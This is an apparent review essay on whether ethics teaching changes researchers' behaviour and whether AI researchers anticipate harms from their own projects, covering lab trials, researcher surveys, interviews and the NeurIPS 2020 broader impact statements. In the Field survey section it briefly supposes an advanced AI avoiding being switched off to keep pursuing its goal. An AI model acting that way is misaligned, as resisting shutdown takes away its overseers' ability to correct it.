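Cech and Finelli suspect that a required course might produce larger changes, since students who chose the elective probably already cared more than average. It is at least as plausible that a required course would produce smaller changes, because students who want to learn about whistleblowing will probably get more out of the lesson than students who have to take it. The pilot had 16 students and no comparison group, so its results can't show which is right.

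### Training whole laboratories

Doctoral students learn much of how to do research from the people they work with, so a lesson taught to only one member of a group may not last once that student is back at work with the others. *A randomized trial of a lab-embedded discourse intervention to improve research ethics* (Plemmons, Baranski and colleagues, 2020) tested training that reached everyone in a group at once. The trial involved 184 people in 34 science and engineering laboratories at the University of California, Riverside, and Scripps Research.

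The researchers randomly assigned the laboratories within each department to a group that received the training or a group that didn't. Trainers visited each laboratory in the first group twice, two weeks apart. The first session, on data management, lasted 90 minutes, and the second, on authorship (who gets named on a paper and in what order), lasted an hour. A volunteer from the laboratory, usually a graduate student, helped prepare the sessions around one of its projects and lead the discussion, so that the head of the laboratory would not dominate it. The trainers also set the project up on the Open Science Framework, a website for sharing data and recording who contributed what. Both groups filled in the same surveys, the last about four and a half months after the training.

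Compared with the control group, members of trained laboratories had roughly twice the odds of saying that discussion in the laboratory had changed their views on ethics, and about eight times the odds of reporting an authorship policy. The researchers caution that the training may have taught people to recognise policies their laboratories already had, rather than led the laboratories to write new ones. Trained members also rated discussion as more respectful, saw ethics as more relevant to their work, and reported fewer disagreements.

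On data management, by contrast, trained members said they understood the reasons for a policy better but were no more likely to report that their laboratory had one (odds ratio 1.03), even though setting one up is a fairly undemanding task. Plemmons and colleagues suggest that scientists may already believe they know how to handle data, whereas few have had training in authorship.

All the outcomes are self-reported. The researchers did not compare author lists or check whether laboratories had archived their data, so the trial can't show whether practice changed. The participants were also unusually willing. The team invited 458 laboratories at Riverside, and 30 completed the study, each receiving $1,000 for student travel.

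The topics differ from anticipating harm. People who argue over authorship are usually in the same room, and each has something to gain or lose, so better conversation can settle much of the dispute. The people a machine learning model might harm are elsewhere and have nobody in the laboratory to speak for them, so a group could discuss its work openly and respectfully without once thinking of them.

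The design would transfer to machine learning more easily than the findings. A researcher could randomly assign machine learning groups to discuss the possible misuse of a current project, then compare what the groups released and to whom. This would take many more groups, because thirty-four laboratories are enough to detect a large shift in survey answers but far too few to detect a rise in ethical changes to projects from one in ten to two in ten.

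### Students' meat purchases

Very few studies of ethics teaching look at what students do outside the classroom. Schwitzgebel's review *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2013) found two studies of honesty in laboratory settings and two sets of data on donations to student charities. Together they suggested no overall effect, but he thought the research too limited to support a conclusion. A larger 2017 review of ethics instruction in the sciences left out behaviour because nearly all the studies had measured things like moral reasoning and knowledge of rules.

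In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) used purchase records to measure students' behavior. They chose the ethics of eating meat partly because students often decide whether to buy it and those purchases are recorded. Students in four large philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside attended discussion groups led by teaching assistants. For one week, about half the groups read an article against eating factory-farmed meat and discussed it for 50 minutes, with the option of watching an 11-minute film. The other groups did the same with an article on giving to charity. The team then obtained anonymized records of 13,642 campus food purchases by 495 of the students.

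Before the lesson, 52% of each group's purchases of at least $4.99 (a threshold that excluded most snacks) contained meat. Afterwards the figure fell to 45% for students who had studied the ethics of eating meat and stayed at 52% for the others. Hardly anyone became a vegetarian, but many students seem to have bought meat a little less often. Before running the study, Cokelet and Singer expected a substantial fall, while Schwitzgebel, whose earlier work had found that professional ethicists behave no better than other professors, expected none.

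The result has some weaknesses. Assignment to groups was only partly random, and all the teaching assistants who led the meat discussions were vegetarians. When the team sent students $10 vouchers for a campus restaurant, the same share of each group, 10%, used them to buy a meal without meat. However, only a third of the vouchers were used.

A second study, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023), partly answered this by repeating the lesson with teaching assistants who had a variety of diets. Meat fell from 51% to 42% of the larger purchases among 113 students who had the lesson, but stayed constant among 226 students from outside the courses. The article also describes an experiment by Jalil, Tasoff and Bustamante at Occidental College, in which economics students heard a talk about the effects of meat on the climate and on health. Meat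 fell from about 58% to 54% of their purchases, then gradually returned to roughly the old level by the end of the academic year.

These experiments are encouraging for anyone who teaches ethics to researchers, since less than an hour of discussion changed what people did when no teacher was watching. But in the 2020 study, an evaluation that asked only for opinions would have been a poor guide to which students changed their behavior, because the correlation between calling factory-farmed meat unethical and buying meat was only −0.13. Even a stated plan to avoid such meat had a correlation of just −0.22 with purchases. Teaching can also fail to have its intended effect. Students who had studied the case for charity were less inclined to say they would avoid spending on luxuries than students who had studied the ethics of eating meat.

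The change in students' lunches shows that ethics teaching can affect behaviour, but it gives no estimate of how much teaching would affect research, because the two choices differ in several ways. A student at a canteen decides alone, several times a week, with a vegetarian dish on the same menu at much the same price. A doctoral student may choose a main project once in several years, jointly with a supervisor and a funder, and can lose months of work by giving it up. The lesson on meat also told students what the harm was and argued for one remedy, whereas training in anticipation asks them to find a harm that nobody has pointed out, often with no agreed remedy. If the fading at Occidental is typical, a lesson in the first year of a doctorate might also wear off before the student chooses a thesis topic.

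### After the course

A few studies have looked at former students at work. Toronto's third evaluation (2024) examined whether students who had taken ethics modules learned more about ethics on their own, and whether they recognised ethical issues better during work placements, some of them in research. The Embedded Ethics Education Initiative reports that modules can have these effects, but that the questions need further assessment. Diane Horton, who leads the evaluations, made a firmer claim, telling the University of Toronto there was evidence that students both identify issues better at work and find the modules helpful in dealing with them. Placements do test whether students notice ethical issues in real work, but usually on projects that someone else has chosen.

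The largest study of longer-term effects, *Learning to prioritize the public good* (2024), uses a survey of a representative sample of practising engineers in the United States, not only those in machine learning. Engineers who recalled being taught in engineering classes about their responsibilities to the public were more likely to have noticed ethical issues at work and to have acted on a concern. Training from employers, professional societies or other parts of college had comparatively little effect. *Are tomorrow's engineers ready to face AI's ethical challenges?*, by Goldenkoff and Cech, reports that in a survey of more than 500 engineers, those with formal training were 30% more likely to have noticed an issue and 52% more likely to have taken action.

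The survey can't establish that the training caused the difference. Engineers reported both their education and their conduct from memory, and those who care about public safety may be more likely both to remember the lesson and to notice the problem. Differences between fields could also explain the result. If engineers who build bridges get more of this training than engineers who write software, and also meet more visible dangers, they will report more of both.

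A smaller survey avoided one of these difficulties by giving everyone a similar incident. Cech and Finelli, in *Does Public Welfare Responsibility Training in Engineering Education Shape Engineering Professionals' Reasoning* (2022), asked 120 working engineers to imagine a problem on a team designing a phone camera, for example that a supervisor had falsified data on whether it recognised all skin tones. Engineers who remembered undergraduate training in their public responsibilities were less likely to call the problem irrelevant to their work and less uncomfortable about reporting it. They were also less likely to say that such things happen all the time, which the researchers treat as a sign that they took the incident more seriously. (An engineer who says that it happens all the time may, of course, just be describing her workplace.)

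*Measuring the Impact of Ethics Education in a Physics Course* (2026) reports that about three-quarters of the former students who responded thought an ethics course had improved their dealings with colleagues and their confidence in resolving dilemmas. These results are again self-reported, and they concern conduct among colleagues more than the effects of research on strangers.

None of these studies follows people from an ethics course to the research they later choose. The closest is a plan, described in a grant summary on Grantome, to interview about 60 master's students in electrical and computer engineering as they move into the workforce. Those interviews would show how the students' thinking develops, though mostly in engineering jobs. Britain's publicly funded centres for doctoral training would be a natural place for a study that follows students into research, because they teach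 responsible innovation to whole cohorts of AI students. No published evaluation appears to have examined whether that teaching affects the students' projects. A department could start by comparing the thesis proposals it already has from doctoral students who entered before and after it introduced a required course.

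## What do AI researchers know and worry about, and do they apply it to their own projects?

Surveys provide fairly good evidence that most AI researchers can name a harm that AI does or might do, and that large majorities want the field to take such harms seriously. They provide almost none on whether the same people look for harm in their own projects. The best evidence on that comes from 20 interviews, which suggest that researchers rarely look until a form requires it or something goes wrong.

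### What researchers say worries them

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that a team at University College London (UCL) ran in June and July 2024. The team collected 43,325 papers from four AI categories of the preprint site arXiv and emailed 99,516 of their authors, chosen at random. Of these, 7.6% started the survey and 5.3% finished it. The analysis covers 4,260 people, about 4% of those invited. People who answered a long questionnaire about AI and society are probably more interested in the subject than those who didn't. Also, 77% worked in universities or research organisations, so the sample includes fairly few people from the companies that train the largest models.

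Among the AI researchers surveyed, 87% said that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, and 9% said that the risks are greater. The 87% includes 54% who saw more benefits than risks and 33% who saw roughly equal amounts (Tech Brew, 2025). In a 2023 survey of the British public, 57% said that the benefits outweigh or balance the risks, and 28% said that the risks are greater.

Researchers can think that AI's benefits outweigh its risks and still think the risks are large. Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025), as summarised by O'Donovan and colleagues, surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and grouped people by how they rated both. The largest group of scientists, 41%, saw high risks and high benefits, compared with only 21% of the public. Another 21% of the scientists were simply positive and 10% were sceptical.

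The UCL team also asked an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They read the 3,718 answers by hand and gave each up to three labels. These are some of the results:

| Worry | Share of answers | What the label covers |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% | People deliberately doing harm with AI |
| Misuse | 9.9% | Incorrect or inappropriate use |
| Misinformation | 8.8% | False or misleading content |
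| Jobs | 7.1% | AI replacing workers |
| Bias | 4.5% | Unfair results |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% | Whether AI follows human values and stays under human control |
| Existential risk | 3.4% | Catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI |
| Nothing | 1.4% | No concern at all |
| Training data | 1.1% | How developers obtain, label and credit data |

Nearly a quarter of the answers concerned how people use AI once it has left the laboratory. Few of those answers were specific. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, who did most of the labelling, notes that respondents often worried about misuse without describing a particular case, which left it unclear who would do what to whom. One wrote, "Its a powerful tool which can be misused in the wrong hands". That falls well short of knowing about a risk, because it identifies neither the hands nor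 the way the tool would help them. (People do type short answers into survey boxes, so many of these respondents could perhaps have said more.)

Other questions were closer to researchers' own work. Two thirds agreed that the people who create AI systems should be held responsible for the systems' real-world effects. Only one in four thought AI companies should be free to train on any publicly available text or images, and 47% of the academics wanted companies to get explicit permission from the original creators. Because the question was about companies, the answers don't show how many of those academics ask permission before they download a public dataset themselves.

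### Greatest worry and believed risk

The 3% finding about existential risk has attracted the most attention. It comes from a question about each person's single greatest worry, so it can't show how many researchers think the risk is real. A researcher might believe that AI has a 10% chance of ending civilisation and is certain to fill elections with forged video, and answer "forged video". This makes the 3% easy to misread. Karanam's full title continues "Our survey suggests not", and O'Donovan and colleagues present the figure as a corrective to the focus on long-term, speculative risks.

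Many researchers may be concerned about a risk even if few name it as their greatest worry. Only 8.8% of the UCL respondents named misinformation, but in a 2023 survey by the research organisation AI Impacts, 86% of researchers said that the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years. Similarly, the 3.4% figure for existential risk does not show that the other respondents dismiss it.

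Similar fears also received separate labels: existential risk, alignment and control, "advanced AI", unspecified worries about safety, and human disempowerment. If no answer received more than one of these labels, the five together make up 12% of answers. Karanam acknowledges that the 3% figure is incomplete, since a larger group worried about alignment and control.

The open question measures what comes to mind without prompting. This is somewhat relevant to whether researchers anticipate harms, because nobody reads them a list of dangers when they plan a project. A minority of respondents mentioned existential risk, and no other concern came up in a majority of answers either.

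*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the AI Impacts survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. The team asked them to suppose that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity. The median researcher gave 5% to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", and 38% of researchers gave it at least 10%. Three further questions, each put to a random subset, were about human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Depending on the wording, between 41% and 51% of respondents gave this at least a 10% chance.

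Several researchers objected to the survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who declined an invitation to take part. He thought many of the questions were written from an existential-risk point of view, and he objected to being asked to assume that such machines will exist. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the questions didn't specify how AI would cause extinction. Others pointed to AI Impacts' funding from organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that prioritises AI risk. Grace replied that at least one survey should find out whether researchers think existential risk is a concern, and that she had written at length on the arguments against expecting extinction.

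Dietterich's point about the assumption is fair for the question about long-run effects, but it can't explain the whole result. One of the extinction questions referred only to "future AI advances", and 47% still gave a probability of at least 10%. Researchers have also expressed serious concern outside AI Impacts' surveys. In a 2022 survey by another team, which used different wording, 36% of 327 computational linguists agreed that decisions by AI systems could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war.

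Dietterich also doubts that most respondents carry out a careful risk analysis, and the survey's data support him. One group estimated the chance that AI advances of any kind would cause extinction or disempowerment. A second group estimated the chance that this would happen because people could not control AI. The second outcome is one case of the first, so it can't be more likely. Yet 51% of the second group put the chance at 10% or more, compared with 47% of the first. The difference is small enough to be chance, but careful forecasters would have differed in the opposite direction. The percentages are better read as a rough sign of concern than as estimates of danger.

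Even strong concern about a problem may not affect what a researcher plans to do. Grace and colleagues gave some respondents a summary of computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that a highly advanced AI system may do exactly what it is asked and still produce a result nobody wanted. Of these respondents, 54% called this a very important problem or among the most important in the field, but they did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI. The survey also found that 70% of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research higher priority, up from 49% in 2016, but researchers can want this without changing their own work.

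### How much they know

Far fewer studies have measured what researchers know about risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people, mostly academics who had published at NeurIPS. About 9% were AI safety researchers, and 78% of all respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

Field then asked how well respondents knew several ideas from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the tendency of intelligent systems to pursue certain subgoals whatever their main goal is. For example, a system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. Only 21% knew the idea well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. (Field writes in the abstract that only 21% had heard of it, which doesn't match the detailed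 results.) More respondents, 47%, knew the broader alignment problem well or fairly well.

Familiarity with a term is an imperfect test of knowledge. Although most respondents did not know instrumental convergence by name, 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, which is close to what the term means. Many also didn't know standard terms from their own field. For example, 43% had never heard of empirical risk minimisation, a basic idea in machine learning theory, or had heard only the name.

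Field suggests that scepticism about AI safety may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it. Respondents who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to say that people overstate catastrophic risks, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion. The causation could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, and safety researchers do so for a living. To test whether reading changes opinions, Field gave each respondent one of four short texts at random, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news article. Opinions hardly changed, but only 87 people finished that part, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect.

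The same survey is also a reason not to make too much of the 78%. In its detailed results, 77% of respondents said technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% said people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. The two views are compatible, but for these respondents "should be concerned" was evidently a mild recommendation.

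### Opinion in 2026

All these surveys are old by the standards of AI. The UCL team collected its answers before the release of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. More recent evidence suggests that researchers are uneasy about the speed of progress. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 35% said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 39% chose faster progress. Opinion may well have shifted, but we can't tell by how much from these figures because the questions were different.

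In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a petition asking the United States government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI research. The petition doesn't show what share of their colleagues agree, but it concerns the signatories' own work, which is rare in this literature.

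*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is less useful here because its 272 experts were not ordinary machine learning researchers. All but three had worked on AI risk for at least two years, and only nine worked at a frontier AI company. Their priorities, which they gave by answering the same questions over several rounds (the Delphi method), are still informative about the risks.

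### Twenty researchers on their own projects

Do and colleagues interviewed 20 computer scientists from 10 universities about their own research. All did applied work that has led or could lead to systems for the public. Half were doctoral students or postdocs and half were professors, and nine worked mainly in AI. All had built systems and had worked in or with industry.

To avoid putting anyone on the spot, the interviewers explained that the topic was fairly new to computer science and asked about habits in each person's laboratory and community as well as their own. All 20 interviewees thought it important to consider unintended consequences, but none did so proactively. Ten said they did not spend enough time thinking about them, and four said they spent none.

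The subject usually came up by accident, when somebody raised a doubt in a lab meeting or a collaborator mentioned a worry. One doctoral student welcomed such comments but found that presenting a project "doesn't necessarily provide an invitation" to make them. Others heard about problems from the public. A student working on augmented and virtual reality changed research topics partly because of Reddit comments on a video of the project. Another student released a demonstration of a language system, expecting few people to try it, as is usual for research prototypes. The public sent it more than a million inputs designed to expose its faults. The student spent nights fixing the system and answering critics, and eventually issued a disclaimer.

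Such experiences led three interviewees to abandon a project or idea, five to seek expert help, three to adjust the project they were working on, and three to find a new direction for research.

The interviewees said they had no method for thinking about consequences earlier. They wanted guidance on when a project needs this kind of thought, which outside experts to bring in, and how much testing is enough before releasing a system. A new professor felt some responsibility but also "so incredibly ill-equipped to do anything useful about it". Tools for this already existed, such as Envisioning Cards, which prompt designers to consider how a technology will affect people, but none of the interviewees reported using any.

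Junior researchers relied on their supervisors to anticipate consequences. One doctoral student supposed that supervisors had spent so long in the field that they would already have realised what the consequences might be. Several senior interviewees believed that students were well prepared because most now take ethics courses. In a laboratory where both beliefs are common, students and supervisors can each assume that the other has considered the consequences.

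Sometimes a supervisor or student did foresee problems. One student's supervisor had rejected an idea because of its possible harmful uses. An assistant professor recalled a student who used material from an ethics class to point out significant issues the professor had missed in a research project. This is only one recollection, but it describes the effect ethics courses are meant to have, which course evaluations have not tested.

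Researchers repeatedly mentioned pressure to publish. One professor described the temptation not to "stop and think about" consequences but to "keep going" and get the results. A doctoral student said consequences were never among the hurdles a project had to clear, unlike technical and theoretical problems. An associate professor in human-computer interaction complained that machine learning researchers can start a project and have a paper written in three months.

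Publication also makes it harder for researchers to pass on what they learn afterwards. Two interviewees discovered harmful consequences only after their papers were out and wanted to add a warning, but found that they would have to retract the paper or add a substantial new contribution to it. Another looked through earlier papers on similar work for documented problems and often found none. If authors leave such problems out, the next team has to discover them again.

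Do and colleagues told researchers in the invitation that the project aimed to help them anticipate unintended consequences, so those who accepted probably cared more than average, which makes their inaction more striking. But 20 interviews are too few to establish how many researchers routinely anticipate harm. Even if the interviewees had been picked at random and none of them did so, the share among all researchers could still be as high as about 14%. The study also dates from 2023, and practice may have changed since.

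### Why concern doesn't reach the project

Researchers might fail to examine their own projects for potential harms because they lack knowledge, their incentives discourage it, or they believe harm is someone else's responsibility. The interviews contain evidence for all three explanations, but not equally strong evidence.

Researchers might not realise that research does harm, or they might not know how to look for harm in a particular project. The first problem seems rare. Only 1.4% of the UCL answers expressed no worry about AI, and 18 of the 20 interviewees had seen unintended consequences of their own work. The second is common, judging by the vague fears of "misuse" and the requests for guidelines. But a missing method can't be the whole explanation, because people who badly want a method usually look for one, and nobody had used the tools that were available.

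The interviewees thought about consequences when a funder, review board or conference made them, and otherwise let the matter drop. Incentives explain this timing well. Companies face a similar problem on a larger scale. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* say that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. MIT Sloan quotes Slattery, a researcher who worked on a late-2025 study of AI risk experts, as saying that the people best placed to reduce the risks are not those most likely to suffer from them.

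If career pressure were the main cause, however, researchers with secure jobs should anticipate consequences more often. None of the four associate or full professors in the study did so routinely either, though one full professor said that junior colleagues lack the time and clarity to think about these issues. Four people are too few to show whether career pressure is the main cause, and even a tenured professor has students who need publications. Lack of time is also an easy reason to give an interviewer, since it puts the blame on the system.

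The interviewees' beliefs about responsibility are more revealing, partly because they are less flattering. Few people rejected responsibility outright. Some attributed that view to colleagues, who supposedly thought that scientists do research and policymakers deal with its effects. What the interviewees themselves tended to believe was that their own project was an exception:

- A professor of natural language processing said that her research was meant to reduce an existing problem, so "it doesn't make sense for me to worry about the negative consequences".
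- A student in computing education said that "researchers like us aren't trying to create something that could be harmful".
- A student who worked on language models thought that anyone who wanted to produce fake news at scale would probably have used a different model.

The last of these may well have been true. But many others, across several fields, also thought their work was too early or too obscure to be misused, and none could explain at what stage it would need a closer look. Without such a threshold, a project can go from idea to prototype to public release while its researchers still think it is too early to worry. Their confidence is also hard to reconcile with their records, since all of them did applied work and about half had released a system to the public.

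This belief also helps explain the survey results. A researcher can agree, as two thirds of the UCL respondents did, that the creators of AI systems should answer for the effects, while taking "creators" to mean the companies that sell AI rather than herself and her coauthors. She can also worry sincerely about malicious use while assuming it happens to other people's models.

Researchers who believe their own project is harmless have no reason to learn a method for anticipating harms or set aside an afternoon to look for them, so this belief could explain much of what looks like ignorance or bad incentives. Incentives may also produce the belief, since a student who needs a paper by the next deadline has a strong motive, of the kind Merton described, to believe that it will hurt nobody. Interviewing 20 people once each can't distinguish these possibilities.

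Teaching researchers more about the dangers of AI in general would probably do little to make them consider the harms of their own projects, because most already accept that AI can do harm. They lack an occasion to ask how their particular dataset or model could do it, and a method for answering. A conference can provide the occasion by requiring an answer from every author. But authors who have no method may write something vague, and those who consider their work too theoretical to hurt anyone can say so.

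## What happened when NeurIPS made every author write about broader impact?

In 2020 NeurIPS required a broader impact statement from every author, and about 90% of accepted papers included some attempt at one. The typical statement was a short paragraph, and authors wrote somewhat more about benefits than harms. In a small survey, most authors believed nobody took the statements into account. The conference dropped the requirement after a year, and nobody measured whether it had changed any research.

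### The rule and the guidance

NeurIPS's *Call For Papers* (2020) introduced a rule that authors had to write about how their research might affect the world, including its "ethical aspects and future societal consequences", and cover both good and bad outcomes. In an announcement that Prunkl and colleagues quote, the organisers said that because the field's work was affecting more and more of society, researchers should consider "potential nefarious uses and the consequences of failure" as well as useful products.

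The call for papers appeared in February, and submissions were due on 5 June. The statement did not count towards the eight-page limit, so it did not reduce the space authors had for their science.

NeurIPS gave authors little help with their impact statements. In its answers to authors' questions, NeurIPS (2020) linked to the 2018 proposal by Hecht and colleagues, a blog post from the Centre for the Governance of AI, and one example in an existing paper. It also suggested wording. Authors with an application in mind could list positive impacts, then possible negative ones, then what might happen if the system failed. Those whose work was theoretical could write "This work does not present any foreseeable societal consequence".

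So authors had ready-made sentences for reporting harms or their absence, but no method for finding them. Prunkl and colleagues warn that very prescriptive guidance can lead to boilerplate and that too little can lead to poor statements, and NeurIPS ran both risks.

NeurIPS's *Reviewer Guidelines* (2020) included two questions on broader impact for reviewers to answer. The first was whether the authors had adequately addressed it, and reviewers could answer yes, no or only partially. The second was whether to flag the paper for ethical concerns, which reviewers had to keep separate from its score. The guidelines did not define "adequately", beyond repeating that authors should discuss both positive and negative outcomes.

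### Could NeurIPS reject a paper on ethical grounds?

Authors had more reason to take the subject seriously if it could cost them a publication. Accounts of whether it could are inconsistent:

- In the call for papers, the organisers warned that a submission "may be rejected for ethical considerations", however good the science. Their examples were work that creates or reinforces unfair bias and work whose main purpose is harm or injury.
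- In the answers to authors' questions, they said that they would not reject a paper solely on the basis of its broader impact section.
- Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022), in *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, write that NeurIPS could not reject a paper solely on ethical grounds in 2020, and that it gained this power in 2021.

The organisers' two positions are compatible. The conference could not reject a harmless paper for a careless statement, but it could reject harmful research however good the statement was. Liu and colleagues' account contradicts the call, but events that year support it. When the rule was new, the computer scientist Michael Littman explained in VentureBeat's *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact and financial conflicts* (2020) that a flagged paper would also need a positive assessment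 from reviewers with expertise in ethics. Prunkl and colleagues report that the organisers sent such reviewers 13 flagged papers with strong technical reviews. The conference rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the broader impact section or removed problematic datasets. Prunkl and colleagues don't give the reasons for the four rejections, but papers with strong technical reviews would normally have had a good chance of acceptance.

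The conditional acceptances also show that a poor statement could delay a paper. But this happened to only a handful of more than 9,400 submissions, so for almost every author the statement carried no practical risk.

### First reactions

The new rule divided opinion immediately. *The recent NeurIPS call for papers requires authors to include a statement* (Ofer, 2020) quoted it on the online forum LessWrong. One commenter replied that machine learning researchers are not trained to analyse effects on society and, without guidance, would "think of wildly different things". Another expected that at worst some papers would gain "extra fluff sections", which seemed worth accepting to make concern about safety more normal. A third predicted that the rule would run into Goodhart's law, by which a measure stops being useful once people start aiming at it.

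Others thought even an imperfect exercise was worthwhile. In a December 2020 story republished by the Center for Genetics and Society, Jack Poulson, the founder of an industry watchdog, said there was "a lot of value even in getting people to think about these things".

### What authors thought of it

The main evidence on how authors experienced the task comes from *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, by Abuhamad and Rheault (2020). Both worked at Element AI, an AI company in Montreal. They circulated an anonymous online questionnaire through Slack channels, mailing lists and social media. Of the 50 people who answered, about 72% were academics and 74% had submitted a paper to NeurIPS that year. Graduate students were the largest group by career stage.

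These are some of the answers from people who had submitted:

- More than 75% believed that nobody took the statements into consideration at all.
- Almost 90% thought it was unclear how reviewers would judge whether a statement was adequate.
- 43.2%, or 16 people, were confident or very confident that their own statement met the requirement.
- 83.8% wrote the statement with their coauthors and no outside help.

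The vast majority spent less than two hours on it, and almost half said it was not challenging.

The survey is too small and too self-selected to represent NeurIPS authors. Anyone who saw the link could answer, so people with strong feelings about the rule were probably more likely to take part. Abuhamad and Rheault did not compare their respondents with the conference's authors. Even if the 37 respondents had been a random sample, the 43.2% would mean only that the true share of confident authors was probably between 29% and 59%. Respondents who had sought outside help seemed to have fewer rejections, but there were at most six of them.

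The belief that nobody considered the statements was not quite right, since the review form had a question about them. But the belief affects how an author spends the last days before a deadline more than the form does. Oddly, many people felt confident about meeting a standard that almost everyone found unclear. They may have assumed that the standard was low, which would have been correct for most papers.

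Respondents disagreed about the exercise. One said, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels", and another admitted to not being "particularly rigorous about it". Some theorists felt they were speculating because their work was so far from any application, and others did not feel qualified. But some supporters found thinking about impact more valuable than the written statement, and one said the rule "forces researchers to reflect on the impact of their research". When asked what would have helped most, 92% wanted examples of good statements. Examples would be easy to provide, and the demand for them suggests that a fair number of people would have been willing to do the task better.

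### What authors wrote

*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collects the statements from all 1,898 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2020, about a fifth of submissions. These are the final versions, which authors could revise after review, so some may be better than the ones reviewers saw. Nobody has studied the statements in rejected papers.

The average statement was 169 words, or about seven sentences, and the median was 138 words. The average was close to the 191 words of the example NeurIPS had linked to, so many authors may have used it as a guide to length.

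Ashurst and colleagues counted 185 papers, or 10%, whose authors had in effect opted out of writing a statement. They assumed that anything over 60 words was a real attempt and read the 361 shorter statements individually. Because 74 of the short statements were ambiguous, another reader might have put the figure anywhere between 7% and 11%. Some authors, for example, implied that the requirement did not apply to them and then mentioned a real application.

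The differences between subjects were much larger:

| Subject area | Accepted papers | Opted out | Average length (words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 195 | 25% | 117 |
| Optimisation | 125 | 24% | 118 |
| Applications | 283 | 2% | 203 |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 77 | 1% | 211 |
| All papers | 1,898 | 10% | 169 |

Theorists unsurprisingly opted out most often, since NeurIPS had told them they could. Still, 75% wrote something. They may have found the question worth answering or worried that a reviewer would hold a one-line answer against them, but we can't tell which from the statements.

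Among applications papers, impact statements in natural language processing averaged 223 words, excluding one exceptionally long one. Those in computer vision averaged only 166, slightly less than the average for the whole conference. Length is a poor measure of quality, but it is hard to see why computer vision papers should have needed fewer words than average, since the field includes face recognition and other techniques useful for surveillance and so had more to discuss than most.

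Authors in academia and industry opted out at similar rates. The rate was 11% for papers by academics alone, 7% for papers from industry alone, and 9% for papers with both kinds of author. The industry figure reflects eight papers that opted out. Statements from teams based entirely in the United States averaged 182 words, compared with 135 for teams based entirely in China. Ashurst and colleagues suggest that attitudes to ethics may differ between the two countries, and that authors who find English harder may write less. Difficulty with English seems enough to explain a gap of two or three sentences.

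### Which harms they mentioned

No one has published the share of all 1,898 statements that discussed a harm. The closest evidence is a count of synonyms by Ashurst and colleagues. About 90% of statements contained a word similar to "positive", and 80% contained one similar to "negative". Statements averaged 4.6 of these positive words and 3.6 of the negative ones. Only 37% contained a synonym for "limitation".

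They rightly call this a crude proxy, because an author could describe in detail how a stalker would use a tool without writing any synonym for "negative", or could write "negative" without identifying a harm. The imbalance is still informative because the organisers had asked for both positive and negative impacts.

In a thematic analysis summarised by Ashurst and colleagues, Nanayakkara and colleagues read 300 broader impact statements, identified recurring themes and labelled the statements by theme. The themes covered how authors expressed a consequence (whether good or bad, how specific and how certain), what area of life it affected, and what they recommended for reducing harm.

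Some authors left out negative effects, said there were none, or mentioned them only briefly. Others wrote only about benefits to their technical field. The most common area of impact was bias, in 24% of the sample, followed by robustness and reliability (21%), privacy (19%), the environment (10%), interpretability (10%) and labour (6%).

Bias and privacy were also among the most common topics in American ethics courses and in technical courses that mentioned ethics, so authors mostly named harms that the field already taught. Those ethics courses did not cover the environment, though, so authors who raised it had probably heard about it elsewhere.

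Deliberate misuse seems to have been less prominent, though the evidence is indirect. The word "malicious" occurs 113 times in the full set of statements, so at most 6% of them contained it. At most 4% contained "surveillance". Some authors will have written "misuse" or "nefarious" instead, so the share that considered hostile users was higher. But in the later UCL survey, malicious use was the most common single worry that researchers had about AI. The contrast fits the interviews by Do and colleagues, in which people tended to see their own project as an exception.

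Liu and colleagues found that, in statements from the following year, authors often denied responsibility for reducing harm or assigned it to others.

### A specific statement and a vague one

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT, had the longest statement, at 4,337 words. The statement discusses possible misuse, fairness and energy use in detail. The paper also lists who worked on the analysis of threats and fairness, so for some authors this was their main contribution.

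The shortest statements read only "Not applicable", which may be a fair answer for a theorem. Another paper's statement is less defensible because it says that the method "brings risk" without elaborating.

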